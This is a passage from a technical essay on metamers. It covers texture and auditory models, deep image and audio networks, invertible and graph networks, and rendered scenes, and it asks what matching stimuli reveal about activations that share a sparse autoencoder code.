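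A second experiment scrambled a single circular patch, centred 6 degrees from where the observer was looking. When the patch fell on a texture, observers performed close to chance even when its radius was nearly 5 degrees. When it fell on a scene-like region, they readily noticed the scrambling at the three largest sizes. The content of the patch would not matter if peripheral vision reduced everything to texture statistics and the model had the right statistics. Wallis and colleagues suspect that the model lacks the visual system's grouping of edges into objects and surfaces. They also replaced the hand-designed statistics with features from a trained image-recognition network, but observers could still tell scenes from their synthesised versions.

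When people compare two synthesised images, any difference they notice must come from something other than the structure that the model leaves out, since neither image contains it. Wallis and colleagues accept that such comparisons may help to separate the contributions of successive brain areas. However, if people cannot tell two synthesised images apart, that is not evidence that either matches the original.

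### Where the synthesis starts

Broderick and colleagues used two simpler models to measure how much the choice of comparison matters. The luminance model keeps only the average brightness of each region. The energy model also keeps the average strength of filter responses at four orientations and six sizes, for a total of 25 numbers per region. Eight people completed 12,960 trials each. In each trial, they saw a very large image twice, with the left or right half changed the second time, and reported which half had changed.

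The experiment also varied the starting image. Synthesis usually begins with white noise, but it can instead begin with an unrelated photograph and adjust it until the measurements match.

| Model | Images compared | Synthesis started from | Critical scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Original and synthesised | White noise | 0.017 |
| Luminance | Two synthesised | White noise | No estimate; performance near chance throughout |
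| Energy | Original and synthesised | White noise | 0.065 |
| Energy | Original and synthesised | Another photograph | 0.068 |
| Energy | Two synthesised | Another photograph | 0.114 |
| Energy | Two synthesised | White noise | 0.252 |

Only one person, an author of the study, did the trials that started from photographs and the luminance trials with two synthesised images. This makes those rows less certain, although the differences between them are large.

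For the energy model, the critical scaling rises almost fourfold, from 0.065 to 0.252, when two noise-based images are compared with each other instead of one being compared with an original. Vision then appears to need much less information, because the model keeps about 35 numbers for every 100 pixels at the smaller scaling and fewer than three at the larger.

Broderick and colleagues attribute the gap to how synthesis samples the set of matching images. Starting from white noise tends to lead to one part of this enormous set, where the images all have the same cloudy look, while starting from a photograph leads to other parts. An image that began as a photograph of tiles kept faint lines between the tiles, and one that began as a photograph of a highway kept traces of power lines. The model was insensitive to these remnants, but the observer could use them to tell the images apart. The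 starting image made almost no difference when the observer compared a synthesised image with the original.

Someone synthesising activations with the same sparse code also has to choose what to start from and which activations to compare. Two activations that both began as random vectors might lead to the same prediction because they lack the same information, so at least some tests should compare a synthesised activation with the real one it matches. Starting from other real activations as well would cover more of the possible differences.

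Results varied across photographs in a different way than in the study by Wallis and colleagues. People began to notice a difference at about the same point for each photograph, but how easily they noticed larger differences varied a lot. Accuracy never rose above 60% for a photograph of a llama, much of which already looked cloudy, even with the largest regions tested, so a test using only images like this one would have made the energy model look nearly complete. Accuracy rose much higher for a view of New York full of straight edges.

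### Sounds that match a model's features

Brain recordings show which part of the brain detected a difference, whereas people's judgements draw on the whole visual system. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, matched sounds on a set of candidate features and compared the responses in different parts of the auditory cortex. Of the perception experiments, this one is closest to a test of an SAE, with the features corresponding to the latents and the brain to the later layers.

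The features came from a standard two-stage model of hearing. The first stage computes how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment, which is roughly what the inner ear sends to the brain. The second applies filters that pick out modulations, the rises and falls in that energy over time or across frequencies. Speech, for example, has strong modulation at about the rate of its syllables.

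Functional MRI measures the response of a voxel, a block of brain tissue a few millimetres across. It tracks blood oxygen, which changes slowly, so each sound produces roughly one number, v. If the model is right, that number should be a weighted sum of the features' average activity:

v = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Here aₖ is the average activity of feature k during the sound, and zₖ is its unknown weight in that voxel. If two sounds have the same value of every aₖ, then v must be the same for both, whatever the weights are. Norman-Haignere and McDermott could therefore test thousands of voxels with one set of sounds, without estimating the weights.

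They also matched the full histogram of each feature's activity over the course of the sound, so the averages stay equal even if neurons transform each feature's activity nonlinearly before it contributes to v. The order of events could still change, which destroyed words and melodies. Many of the synthesised sounds were plainly unnatural, but at this level of the model they were indistinguishable from the originals.

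The experiment used 36 ten-second natural sounds, including speech and music. The study measured error as the average squared difference between responses within matched pairs, divided by the average expected if the pairing were random. This is essentially the ratio R with squared differences, so an error of 0 means identical responses.

Correlation would have missed an important kind of failure. Suppose a voxel's responses to three natural sounds are 2, 4 and 6, and its responses to the matched versions are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but the voxel responds half as strongly to the matched sounds. The squared differences are 1, 4 and 9, which average about 4.7. The average squared difference across all nine pairings of a natural sound with a matched one is about 7.3. Dividing the first average by the second gives a normalised error of 0.64.

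In the primary auditory cortex, which receives sound information first, the error was close to 0 after correction for measurement noise. The error rose with distance from this region and approached 1 in some voxels. One voxel in the primary region had an uncorrected error of 0.101, only slightly more than the 0.094 between two measurements of its responses to the same sounds. A voxel outside the region had an error of 0.729, compared with 0.082 between repeated measurements. The researchers found the same contrast in both hemispheres of all eight people they scanned most.

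The researchers also summarised the voxels with six typical response patterns from their earlier work. Four of these had errors between 0.06 and 0.26. The pattern that responds mainly to speech had an error of 0.45, and the one that responds mainly to music had 0.55. Both responded much more weakly to the synthesised sounds. The music pattern still responded more strongly to synthesised music than to other synthesised sounds, so the modulations seem to account for part of its response.

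Matching fewer features showed which ones responses in the primary region depend on. Sounds that shared only the output of the first stage, and so had about the same mix of frequencies, produced clearly different responses even in the primary region. Also matching modulations over time or across frequencies brought the responses closer, but the error approached 0 only when the sounds matched on both. A researcher could vary an SAE's dictionary size or sparsity in the same way and look for the point at which mismatches disappear.

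### Why good predictions can mislead

Researchers usually evaluate a model of the brain by fitting its weights on some natural sounds and predicting the responses to others. When Norman-Haignere and McDermott tested the same model this way, it also did fairly well outside the primary region, where the matched sounds had revealed large errors. A larger set of 165 natural sounds gave a similar result.

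The conflict arises because natural sounds combine properties that synthesis can separate. For example, a brain region might respond to the consonants and vowels of speech. In everyday recordings these occur together with the rhythm of syllables, so a model that measures only rhythm can predict the region's response. A sound synthesized to match only the rhythm lacks the consonants and vowels, so the region responds less. More recordings of natural speech would not have revealed the problem, because the two properties would still occur together.

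An SAE latent could mislead researchers in this way if it correlates with a variable that the later layers use. It may then predict the model's behaviour very well on ordinary text without capturing the variable itself. Holding the SAE's latents fixed while changing the rest of the activation can show whether the latent captures the variable or only correlates with it.

A voxel pools many neurons, so some of them could respond differently to two matched sounds without changing the total. Norman-Haignere and McDermott suggest that this may be why the filters have proved inadequate in recordings from single neurons in animals, even in the primary region. A low error also doesn't single out one model, because several other sets of modulation filters had matching statistics on the same sounds.

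The result also depends on the listener's species. *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* made the same comparison in ferrets. In two example ferret voxels, the error was 0.084 inside the primary region and 0.13 outside it. In the human examples, it was 0.080 inside and 0.67 outside. The features that explained most of the ferret's responses in both places missed much of what drove the human voxel outside the primary region.

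### Textures and noise in V1 and V2

Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues (2013), in *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates*, used a similar design for vision. They took photographs of 15 kinds of texture and synthesised two versions of each. The first matched the photograph on the full set of Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics. The second was noise that matched only the photograph's spectrum, which is the overall amount of contrast at each orientation and level of detail. Both versions therefore matched on the properties that a standard account of V1 emphasises, but only the first had the correlations that give a texture such as bark its characteristic appearance.

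In macaque monkeys, most V2 neurons responded more strongly to the textures than to the noise, whereas V1 neurons generally did not. Brain scans of people showed a similar difference between the two areas. The spectrum therefore describes what drives V2 poorly, though it works reasonably well for V1 in this comparison. V2 receives most of its input from V1, so the correlations must be recoverable from the activity of V1 neurons as a group, even if they hardly change how strongly the average V1 neuron responds. Information can pass through one stage without obviously affecting it and still affect the next. This is a reason to measure what a network's later layers do as well as the activation that an SAE describes.

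Some textures are easier than others for people to tell from noise, and Freeman and colleagues then compared these differences with the recordings. The size of the V2 response to a texture's extra structure predicted how easily people detected that structure, but the V1 response did not.

That is a correlation across kinds of texture, and it does not show that people base their judgements on V2. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* looked for a more direct link by recording from monkeys while they made choices about textures. The difference between V1 and V2 appeared again, but the relationship between neural activity and choices varied across animals and tasks, and the neurons most sensitive to the textures were not reliably more closely linked to the choices. The matched images are therefore better evidence of what V2 responds to than of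 how the brain uses those responses.

### Searching with people's responses

All these experiments start with a model and test whether its metamers are also metamers for a person or a brain. Feather and colleagues did the same with trained networks. If the model is poor, its metamers may reveal that it is wrong without showing which changes people overlook. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) describes multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, a method that searches for those changes by using people's answers to decide which image to make next.

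The method still needs a model to determine the directions in which to change an image. The study used an image-recognition network trained to resist adversarial examples. For an early, a middle and a late layer, the researchers measured how strongly each pair of filters responded together, summed over all positions in the image. This measure is related to Portilla and Simoncelli's averaged products. The researchers then extracted three directions per layer that accounted for much of the variation across 1,000 natural images.

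The search itself works like a hearing test that turns the volume down until the patient starts to miss the tones:

1. The computer changes a reference image by some amount along one direction.
2. The participant sees the reference and the changed image, then one of them again, and says which it was.
3. After two correct answers in a row, the computer makes the next change smaller. After a mistake, it makes the next change larger.

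The size of the change settles at the level where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 0.5. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is about 0.707. Eight participants completed this procedure for three layers, three directions per layer, increases and decreases, and three distances from the centre of gaze, for a total of 54 conditions with 25 trials each.

People tolerated much larger changes along the early-layer directions than along the late-layer ones. At 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, the average thresholds were 50.7 for the early layer, 0.51 for the middle layer and 0.17 for the late layer. The units depend on how each layer's features vary across natural images, so comparing the thresholds directly could exaggerate the difference. Kamao and colleagues also compared the images themselves, using pixel contrast and three measures of visual similarity,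 and again found that people tolerated the largest changes for the early layer. They interpret this as poorer agreement between human vision and the network at early stages. Thresholds for the early and middle layers also rose with distance from the centre of gaze, while those for the late layer changed little.

Guessing gives 50% correct, so at the 70.7% thresholds people already notice the change on some trials, and any true metamers must differ less from the reference. The search also covered only three directions per layer, all from one network's features. People might never notice a change in some other direction.

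## Metamers synthesised from deep networks

Each participant in the *MAME* experiment answered 1,350 questions, because nobody can record all the activity in a visual system and calculate which changes would leave it the same. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation and compute how it depends on every pixel. They can then choose a stage of the network, construct an image that produces the same activations there as a reference image, and ask people what they see in it.

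### How the synthesis works

Feather and colleagues made metamers of images in five steps:

1. Run the network on a reference image and record its activations at one stage, A.
2. Make an image of white noise and record its activations at the same stage, A′.
3. Compute the normalised distance between them, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Compute how this distance depends on each pixel, and adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that shrinks it fastest. The network's weights stay fixed.
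5. Record A′ again and repeat, for 24,000 adjustments in all.

At first, each adjustment could move the image by a distance of up to 1. This limit halved every 3,000 steps and ended at 1/128. For sounds, the procedure adjusted the waveform instead of the pixels.

The procedure changes the noise only to match the chosen stage, so the result can keep properties of the noise that this stage ignores. Suppose the first stage of a toy network receives two numbers, p and q, and passes on only their sum. The reference (3, 1) gives 4, and noise of (0, 1) gives 1. Raising p and raising q close the gap equally fast, so the procedure raises both by 1.5 and stops at (1.5, 2.5). The sum is now 4, but q is still larger than p by 1, as it was in the noise.

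ReLU units can stall the search. Suppose a unit outputs 3 for the reference, but its input for the noise image is −2, so it outputs 0. Raising the input to −1.9 still gives 0, so step 4 finds no useful adjustment. White noise leaves many units in this position. Feather and colleagues avoided this by computing the adjustments as if the ReLU at the matched stage had a slope of 1 everywhere, which pushes the unit's input up until it passes zero. The activations still came from the real ReLU. The encoders of most sparse autoencoders also have flat regions like this.

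Each metamer also had to pass two checks. The first was the comparison with random pairs, of which there were a million, drawn from the training data. Two of the three measures of similarity were correlations. The third was the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

10 log₁₀ (‖A‖² / ‖A − A′‖²)

A normalised distance of 0.1, for example, gives a ratio of 20 decibels. A metamer passed the first check only if it fell outside the range of the random pairs on all three measures. For the second check, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the reference. Very few metamers passed the first check and failed the second.

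### Why a match carries forward

In a feedforward network, each stage computes its activations from those of the previous stage. If two images produce identical activations at stage 5, they also do so at every later stage, and the network must give them the same label. Their activations at stages 1 to 4 can still differ. The set of exact metamers for an image therefore stays the same or grows from one stage to the next. When a match is only approximate, later stages might magnify the remaining difference, and the label check guards against this.

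Residual connections complicate the choice of what to match. Suppose a block computes x + h(x), with h(x) = x². The inputs 2 and −2 both give h(x) = 4, but the block outputs 6 for 2 and 2 for −2. Matching h(x) alone therefore does not ensure a match at later stages. Feather and colleagues synthesised metamers only from stages where all the branches had rejoined. The equivalent in a transformer is to match the residual stream rather than the output of a single component. A synthesised text would also have to match at every token that later layers read.

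### Inverting a network with and without priors

Reconstructing images from activations was already an established way to study networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a similar search but added two penalties to the distance. One discouraged extreme pixel values, and the other, total variation, grew with the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 3 and a uniform grey row has 0, so the search favours smooth images.

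Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn activations back into images. This second network recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers of an image-recognition network, and even from the probabilities that network assigned to each class. However, the second network could also use what it had learned about how images usually look.

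Both methods combine the activations with a prior, which is knowledge or assumptions about natural images that come from outside the activations. A prior makes the reconstructions easier to look at but hides how little the activations may determine on their own. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) started from noise, matched individual layers of image and audio networks, and tested whether people could recognise the results. People could recognise metamers matched at an early layer but not those matched at a deep one. Metamers from each network also became hard for other networks to recognise at about the same depth.

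### What people recognised

The 2023 study extended this work to many more networks. In its image experiments, participants saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and then a burst of noise, before clicking one of 16 category icons, such as a bear, a bicycle or a clock. The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each category, and no participant saw two versions of the same photograph. Guessing would give about 6% correct. In a laboratory version of the task, people had named about 89% of natural images correctly.

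The first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th at the time on a benchmark of how well models predict brain responses. For all five, human recognition of the metamers fell with each successive network stage and ended near chance, although each network classified its own metamers as well as the photographs. Many metamers from late stages looked like noise, and people's mistakes on them had no detectable pattern. Five more networks, trained on larger datasets, gave the same result.

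For sounds, people heard a two-second clip of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words, so chance was about 0.1%. Recognition again fell steeply for metamers from the late stages of both networks in the experiment. The word task is harder than the image task because a vague impression of a sound is unlikely to identify one word out of 793, while a blurry outline may be enough to pick one of 16 icons.

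Networks trained without labels also produce unrecognisable metamers, so the cause isn't only that training on labels lets a network discard everything else about an image. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different versions of an image, such as two crops of it. Some of these had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition still approached chance at the final stages. Training networks on images with scrambled textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers more recognisable.

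### Training that made metamers more recognisable

At each step of adversarial training, a program finds a small change to the image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right answer for the changed image. People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks significantly better than those from a standard network. Training with random changes of the same size gave no such benefit, so training on altered images does not by itself explain the gain. For every network, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images.

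The audio networks begin with a fixed imitation of the inner ear, like the first stage of the hearing model that Norman-Haignere and McDermott tested. Applying the changes to this stage's output during training improved the metamers more than applying them to the waveform. One of the five networks trained with waveform changes showed no significant improvement over the standard network.

An image network built to reduce aliasing also produced much more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, though not at the final ones. Aliasing can occur when a network shrinks its activations by keeping only every second value, as many image networks do. A row of stripes with values 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, and so does a uniform white row, so the network cannot tell them apart. If the network averages neighbouring values first, the stripes become 0.5, 0.5 and the white row stays at 1, 1. Researchers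 could therefore trace some of a network's unwanted invariance to how it shrinks its activations.

### Exact metamers without a search

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made metamers without a gradual search. They trained an image network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and each list corresponds to exactly one image. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The classifier ignores the rest, which Jacobsen and colleagues call nuisance variables.

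To make a metamer, they took the class scores from one image and the nuisance variables from another, and ran the network backwards:

metamer = F⁻¹(scores of image 1, nuisance variables of image 2)

A reversible version of the toy network could turn (p, q) into the sum p + q and the difference p − q, and classify by the sum alone. Combining the sum from (3, 1), which is 4, with the difference from (1, 5), which is −4, and running the network backwards gives the input (0, 4). The classifier must treat (0, 4) exactly like (3, 1), because both sum to 4.

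On ImageNet, the metamers looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A researcher could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores by choosing the second image. The network was reasonably accurate for its time. Its top answer was wrong for 29.5% of test images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50, two common networks. A gradient search on an ordinary network, ResNet152, produced the same kind of failure, though the scores matched only approximately.

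The study also tested a network on a problem with a simply defined right answer, which was to classify points in 100 dimensions by whether they lie on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy. Within the planes that contained a metamer, however, Jacobsen and colleagues could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's classification. A second classifier, trained only on the nuisance variables, did not make this mistake, so the variables that the first classifier ignored still contained information about the radius.

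Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective. If y is the correct label, z₁ the class scores and z₂ the nuisance variables, the information that the image x carries about the label divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z₁) + I(y; z₂ | z₁)

The second term is what the nuisance variables add once the scores are known. Ordinary training increases the first term, and stops improving the network once the scores predict the labels in the training set. Suppose every cow in that set stands on grass. The network can then recognise cows by the grass and leave their shape among the nuisance variables, which doesn't hurt its accuracy until it is shown a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while training the network to make that classifier fail. They proved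 that this removes the problem under certain assumptions about how new images differ from the training set.

### Robustness and invariance come apart

A network that resists adversarial examples may still ignore changes that people react to. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between resistance to adversarial examples and how well people recognised the final-stage metamers. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

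The same pattern appeared in two versions of AlexNet, an older image network. One had reduced aliasing, and the other began with filters modelled on V1. They resisted adversarial examples equally well, and better than the standard AlexNet, but people recognised far more of the metamers from the version with reduced aliasing.

Robust training teaches a network to keep its answer whenever a change to the image is smaller than some limit, but some changes below the limit do alter what the image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robust networks were more likely than undefended ones to miss these changes. This result may be compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, because the tests differed. The 2019 work searched for small changes that alter the correct label, whereas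 Feather and colleagues started from noise and did not require the final image to be close to a natural one. Adversarial training may remove many strange invariances far from natural images while adding a few harmful ones close to them.

Recognition of metamers was also unrelated to how well networks handled unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, and to how well their activations predicted brain responses. The correlations with brain prediction were modest at best, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

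### What other networks recognise

If a network discards only information irrelevant to its task, another network with the same task should still recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, and did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of audio networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

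This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one particular network rather than to the task. People might also have invariances specific to each person, in which case we could infer little from the failures about how networks differ from brains. Nobody can check this directly, because synthesising a person's metamers would require access to their neural activity. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing removed some of these invariances from networks, so a recognition system need not have them all.

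They also suggest that the brain may keep information that is irrelevant to the task at hand. It could represent a word and the speaker's voice along separate directions and read off whichever it needs. A listener would then recognise a word in any voice even though every stage of hearing kept information about the voice. A network trained only to name words does not need to keep that information.

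Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, matched a single image to the activations of several networks. They cycled through the networks, making ten adjustments for each at a time and 40,000 in total. The image must be a metamer for every network, so it can differ from the reference only in ways that they all ignore. In the toy case, suppose one network keeps p + q and another keeps p + 2q. A metamer of (3, 1) for both must satisfy p + q = 4 and p + 2q = 5, and the only solution is (3, 1) itself.

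In earlier experiments, other networks usually recognised fewer than 20% of late-stage metamers. Here they recognised 42% on average, when the metamers were matched about 80% of the way through each network. Groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, did well, but groups of ordinary image transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise, so an image can look natural without keeping what a classifier needs. Lukas and colleagues did not test whether people recognise the images. Their evidence that the images are more "human-like" comes from other networks, automatic measures of image quality and how example images look.

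### Graphs

The method also works on inputs that people can't perceive directly. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each node has a list of features, and each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the links fixed and searched for new features that produced the same first-layer activations as the original ones.

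They also derived how many directions are free for a single node. If the node's combined feature vector has d entries and r is the rank of the matrix of derivatives (the number of independent directions in which a tiny change affects the activations), then

number of free directions = d − r

This is the same subtraction as 31 − 3 = 28 for colour, applied near one point of a nonlinear function. A layer with 16 units has a rank r of at most 16, so a vector with 1,000 features has at least 984 free directions. Widening the layer can raise r. In the experiments, widening it to 32 and then 64 units steadily improved scores on a measure of whether inputs receive the same labels if, and only if, they are similar.

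For GCN, a common graph network, the new features on the Cora dataset had a cosine similarity of only 11% to the originals, yet 96% of nodes kept their label. The 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated feature lists would be. With the links fixed, identical first-layer activations would have kept every label the same, so the match was imperfect. On another dataset, Squirrel, only 84% of nodes kept their label. These are near-metamers, and the label check that Feather and colleagues used would have rejected the nodes whose labels changed.

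When Xu and colleagues searched for different links instead of different features, they got graphs almost identical in structure to the originals, but only about 80% of labels agreed. They conclude that metamers of this kind do not exist for the two networks they tested. Their failed search is weak evidence for this, because links are either present or absent, which makes a search by small adjustments much harder, and a better method might succeed.

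### Rendered scenes

Noise-like images show that a network ignores something, but not what it ignores. Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, made the changes easier to interpret by adjusting a three-dimensional scene rather than pixels. A renderer computes how light travels through the scene to a camera and how each pixel depends on an object's shape or material. The search can then, for example, start from a sphere and reshape it until a network's activations match those for a dragon, with the lighting and material held fixed.

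To set a success criterion, they first reconstructed each scene by matching its pixels directly and recorded how similar the network's activations became to those for the original scene. A later reconstruction that matched only the activations counted as a metamer if it reached at least that similarity. All but four of the material searches succeeded, compared with only 15 of roughly 70 shape searches. Materials have fewer adjustable properties, and a small change in one affects the whole image smoothly.

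The most striking shape came from ResNet50. The reconstructed dragon looked like a spiky blob that no person would call a dragon, but the network's activations for it had a cosine similarity of 0.972 with those for the original, against a baseline of 0.994. This narrowly missed the criterion, so the shape is not strictly a metamer.

The baselines make some of the counts hard to compare. One dragon counted as a metamer for the VGG network at a similarity of 0.578 because its baseline, the pixel-based reconstruction, had reached only 0.519. A monkey's head failed for ResNet50 at 0.995 because its baseline was 0.997. With a version of ResNet50 trained on altered textures, a dog reached its best similarity, 0.998, after a single round of adjustments to a sphere. Beilharz and Wallis take such high values as a sign that this network's activations suit the task especially well. It seems more likely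 that almost any rendered object scores close to 1 in that network, since one round gives little opportunity to shape a sphere into a dog.

A comparison with unrelated objects can settle such doubts. Beilharz and Wallis did make this comparison for one dragon scene, scoring 1,000 random objects against the target with a similarity measure called LPIPS. The random objects scored clearly lower than the reconstructions, and searches with different random starts all ended at similar values.

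### Is the procedure to blame?

Late-stage metamers may look like noise because the search was poor, started from noise, or used no prior over natural images. If so, they would reveal more about the search than about the network.

There is strong evidence that a poor search does not explain why people often fail to recognise the metamers. Correlations between the activations of metamers and references were typically close to 1, and the small variations in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. Feather and colleagues also tried other optimisation procedures, which changed the look of the images somewhat but left human recognition poor. The reversible network needs no search, and its metamers match the reference activations exactly.

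The starting point affects what the images look like, as the toy network showed. But leftover noise can survive only if it makes no difference to the matched stage, so its presence is evidence of an invariance. The same white noise led to recognisable metamers at early stages, and to more recognisable ones in adversarially trained networks. Jacobsen and colleagues used natural images instead of noise for the nuisance variables and found equally severe failures. The starting point could, however, make comparisons between networks misleading. The search may not sample all metamers evenly, so it could reach strange regions more often for one network than for another. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully exclude this.

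Feather and colleagues repeated their synthesis for the standard AlexNet with Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties as priors. People recognised the resulting metamers better than those made without the penalties, but less well than metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet and far less well than natural images. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. At the strongest smoothness setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first ReLU stage passed the checks, so Feather and colleagues used weaker settings at early stages.

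Smoothness is a crude prior, though, since a featureless grey image is also smooth. Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained network had a much better prior, and it recovered a rough version of the original picture even from class probabilities. So late activations may narrow down the possibilities considerably among natural images, while among all possible images they still allow some that no person would recognise. Which of these matters depends on the claim under test. Anyone who claims that a network represents objects as people do, for any image, has to explain the unrecognisable metamers. Refuting the narrower claim that its activations distinguish ordinary photographs would require metamers that are themselves plausible photographs.

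### From image networks to decompositions

Metamers synthesised from the late stages of standard networks matched the original activations with correlations near 1, but people's recognition of them fell to chance. A close match covers only the information the network kept, so another system could still rely heavily on what the network discarded. Similarly, two activations could have practically the same sparse autoencoder code and still differ in most of what the later layers need.

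Results from network metamers may not carry over to SAEs, because those metamers were tested on people. People did not learn to see from a network's activations, so it is not very surprising that they rely on information the network discards. An SAE learns to reconstruct the same activations that the later layers take as input. Its omissions should therefore be less drastic, at least on ordinary text, though they may still do harm.

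The tests on networks also suggest a quick way to screen decompositions. Other networks' responses predicted fairly well which metamers people would recognise, so researchers could test metamers on networks first and save the human experiments for the most informative cases. With SAEs, one could synthesise a pair of activations that have the same code in one SAE, then encode both with a second SAE trained differently. If the second gives them clearly different codes, the first has discarded information that the second keeps. The later layers might not use that information, but it would be sensible to test such pairs first.

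The sphere that scored 0.998 as a dog shows why any match score needs to be compared with scores for unrelated pairs. Sparse codes can also make unrelated activations look like a match, because most latents are zero for any given activation. Two codes that each have 50 active latents out of 16,000 share at least 15,900 zeros, so counting the entries that agree would give a match above 99% before the search began.

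## Activations and inputs that share a sparse code

Making a metamer for a deep network takes thousands of small adjustments because many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and a late stage. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has only one layer, so a researcher who knows its weights can work out exactly which activations share a given activation's code and choose among them directly.

### The changes that leave a code alone

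Before the function σ, latent i has the value

pᵢ = wᵢ · x + aᵢ

where wᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix W and aᵢ is an offset. In a JumpReLU SAE, the latent's strength is pᵢ if pᵢ exceeds the threshold θᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Adding a change v to the activation moves each pᵢ by wᵢ · v. So x and x + v have the same code exactly when

wᵢ · v = 0 for every active latent i, and

wⱼ · v ≤ θⱼ − pⱼ for every inactive latent j.

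The first condition requires v to be perpendicular to the encoder rows of all the active latents, since any other change would alter the strength of at least one of them. The second lets an inactive latent's value change as long as it doesn't rise above its threshold.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the SAE has one latent for each. A latent's value equals its number if that number is above a threshold of 1, and is 0 otherwise. The activations (2, 0.5) and (2, 0.9) then share the code (2, 0), because 0.5 and 0.9 are both below the threshold. If a later layer computes x₁ + 10x₂, it gets 2 + 5 = 7 from the first activation and 2 + 9 = 11 from the second, and nobody could predict this difference from the code.

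Raising x₂ to 1.1 would switch the second latent on, so (2, 1.1) is not a metamer of the other two. Lowering x₂ by any amount leaves the code unchanged, so even (2, −50) has the code (2, 0). A third latent with the value −x₂ and a threshold of 1 would keep x₂ between −1 and 1, but the later layer's result could still range from −8 to 12.

For a ReLU SAE, the thresholds are all 0. For TopK, an inactive latent only has to stay below the weakest active one, so its value can vary widely. In the earlier example with values of 3.0, 1.5, 0.4 and −1.2, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 3.0, so the 1.5 could rise to 2.9 without changing the code. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 also keeps the 1.5, so any change to that value would change the code.

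### How many directions, and how far

Each activation in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, has 2,304 numbers. If 60 latents are active, the first condition amounts to 60 equations, which leave at least 2,304 − 60 = 2,244 independent directions free. More are free if some of the 60 encoder rows are weighted sums of the others. Sixty is an ordinary number for SAEs on this model. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested 29 public SAEs for one of its middle layers, with sparsities from 20 to 200 active latents.

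The same kind of subtraction gave 28 free directions for colour. The cones have the same three sensitivity curves for every light, so a metameric black for one light is a metameric black for all of them. In an SAE, however, different activations have different active latents, so the free directions differ too. The full encoder matrix usually has no null space because there are more latents than dimensions. The values p₁, p₂ and so on therefore normally determine x, and information is lost only when σ sets most of them to zero.

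The inequalities limit how far the activation can move. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU SAEs for this model with between about 16,400 and one million latents. With 60 latents active, even the smallest of these SAEs has more than 16,000 inactive ones, and each adds an inequality. Along a direction u of length 1, the activation can move a distance of

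t = the smallest value of (θⱼ − pⱼ) / (wⱼ · u)

taken over the inactive latents for which wⱼ · u is positive. Suppose three inactive latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 2 below their thresholds, and their values of wⱼ · u are 0.1, 0.02 and −0.3. The first would switch on after a distance of 5 and the second after a distance of 10, while the third moves further below its threshold. The limit is therefore 5.

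A rough calculation indicates how much the number of latents matters. If every encoder row had length 1 and pointed in a random direction, a step of length 1 would change a typical latent's value by about 1/48, where 48 is the square root of the activation dimension, 2,304. The most affected of 16,000 latents would change by about four times as much, so its value would rise by 1 after a distance of about 12. Real encoder rows are not random, and the dictionary may have many latents close to the directions that matter most to the later layers, which would shorten the permitted distance in those directions.

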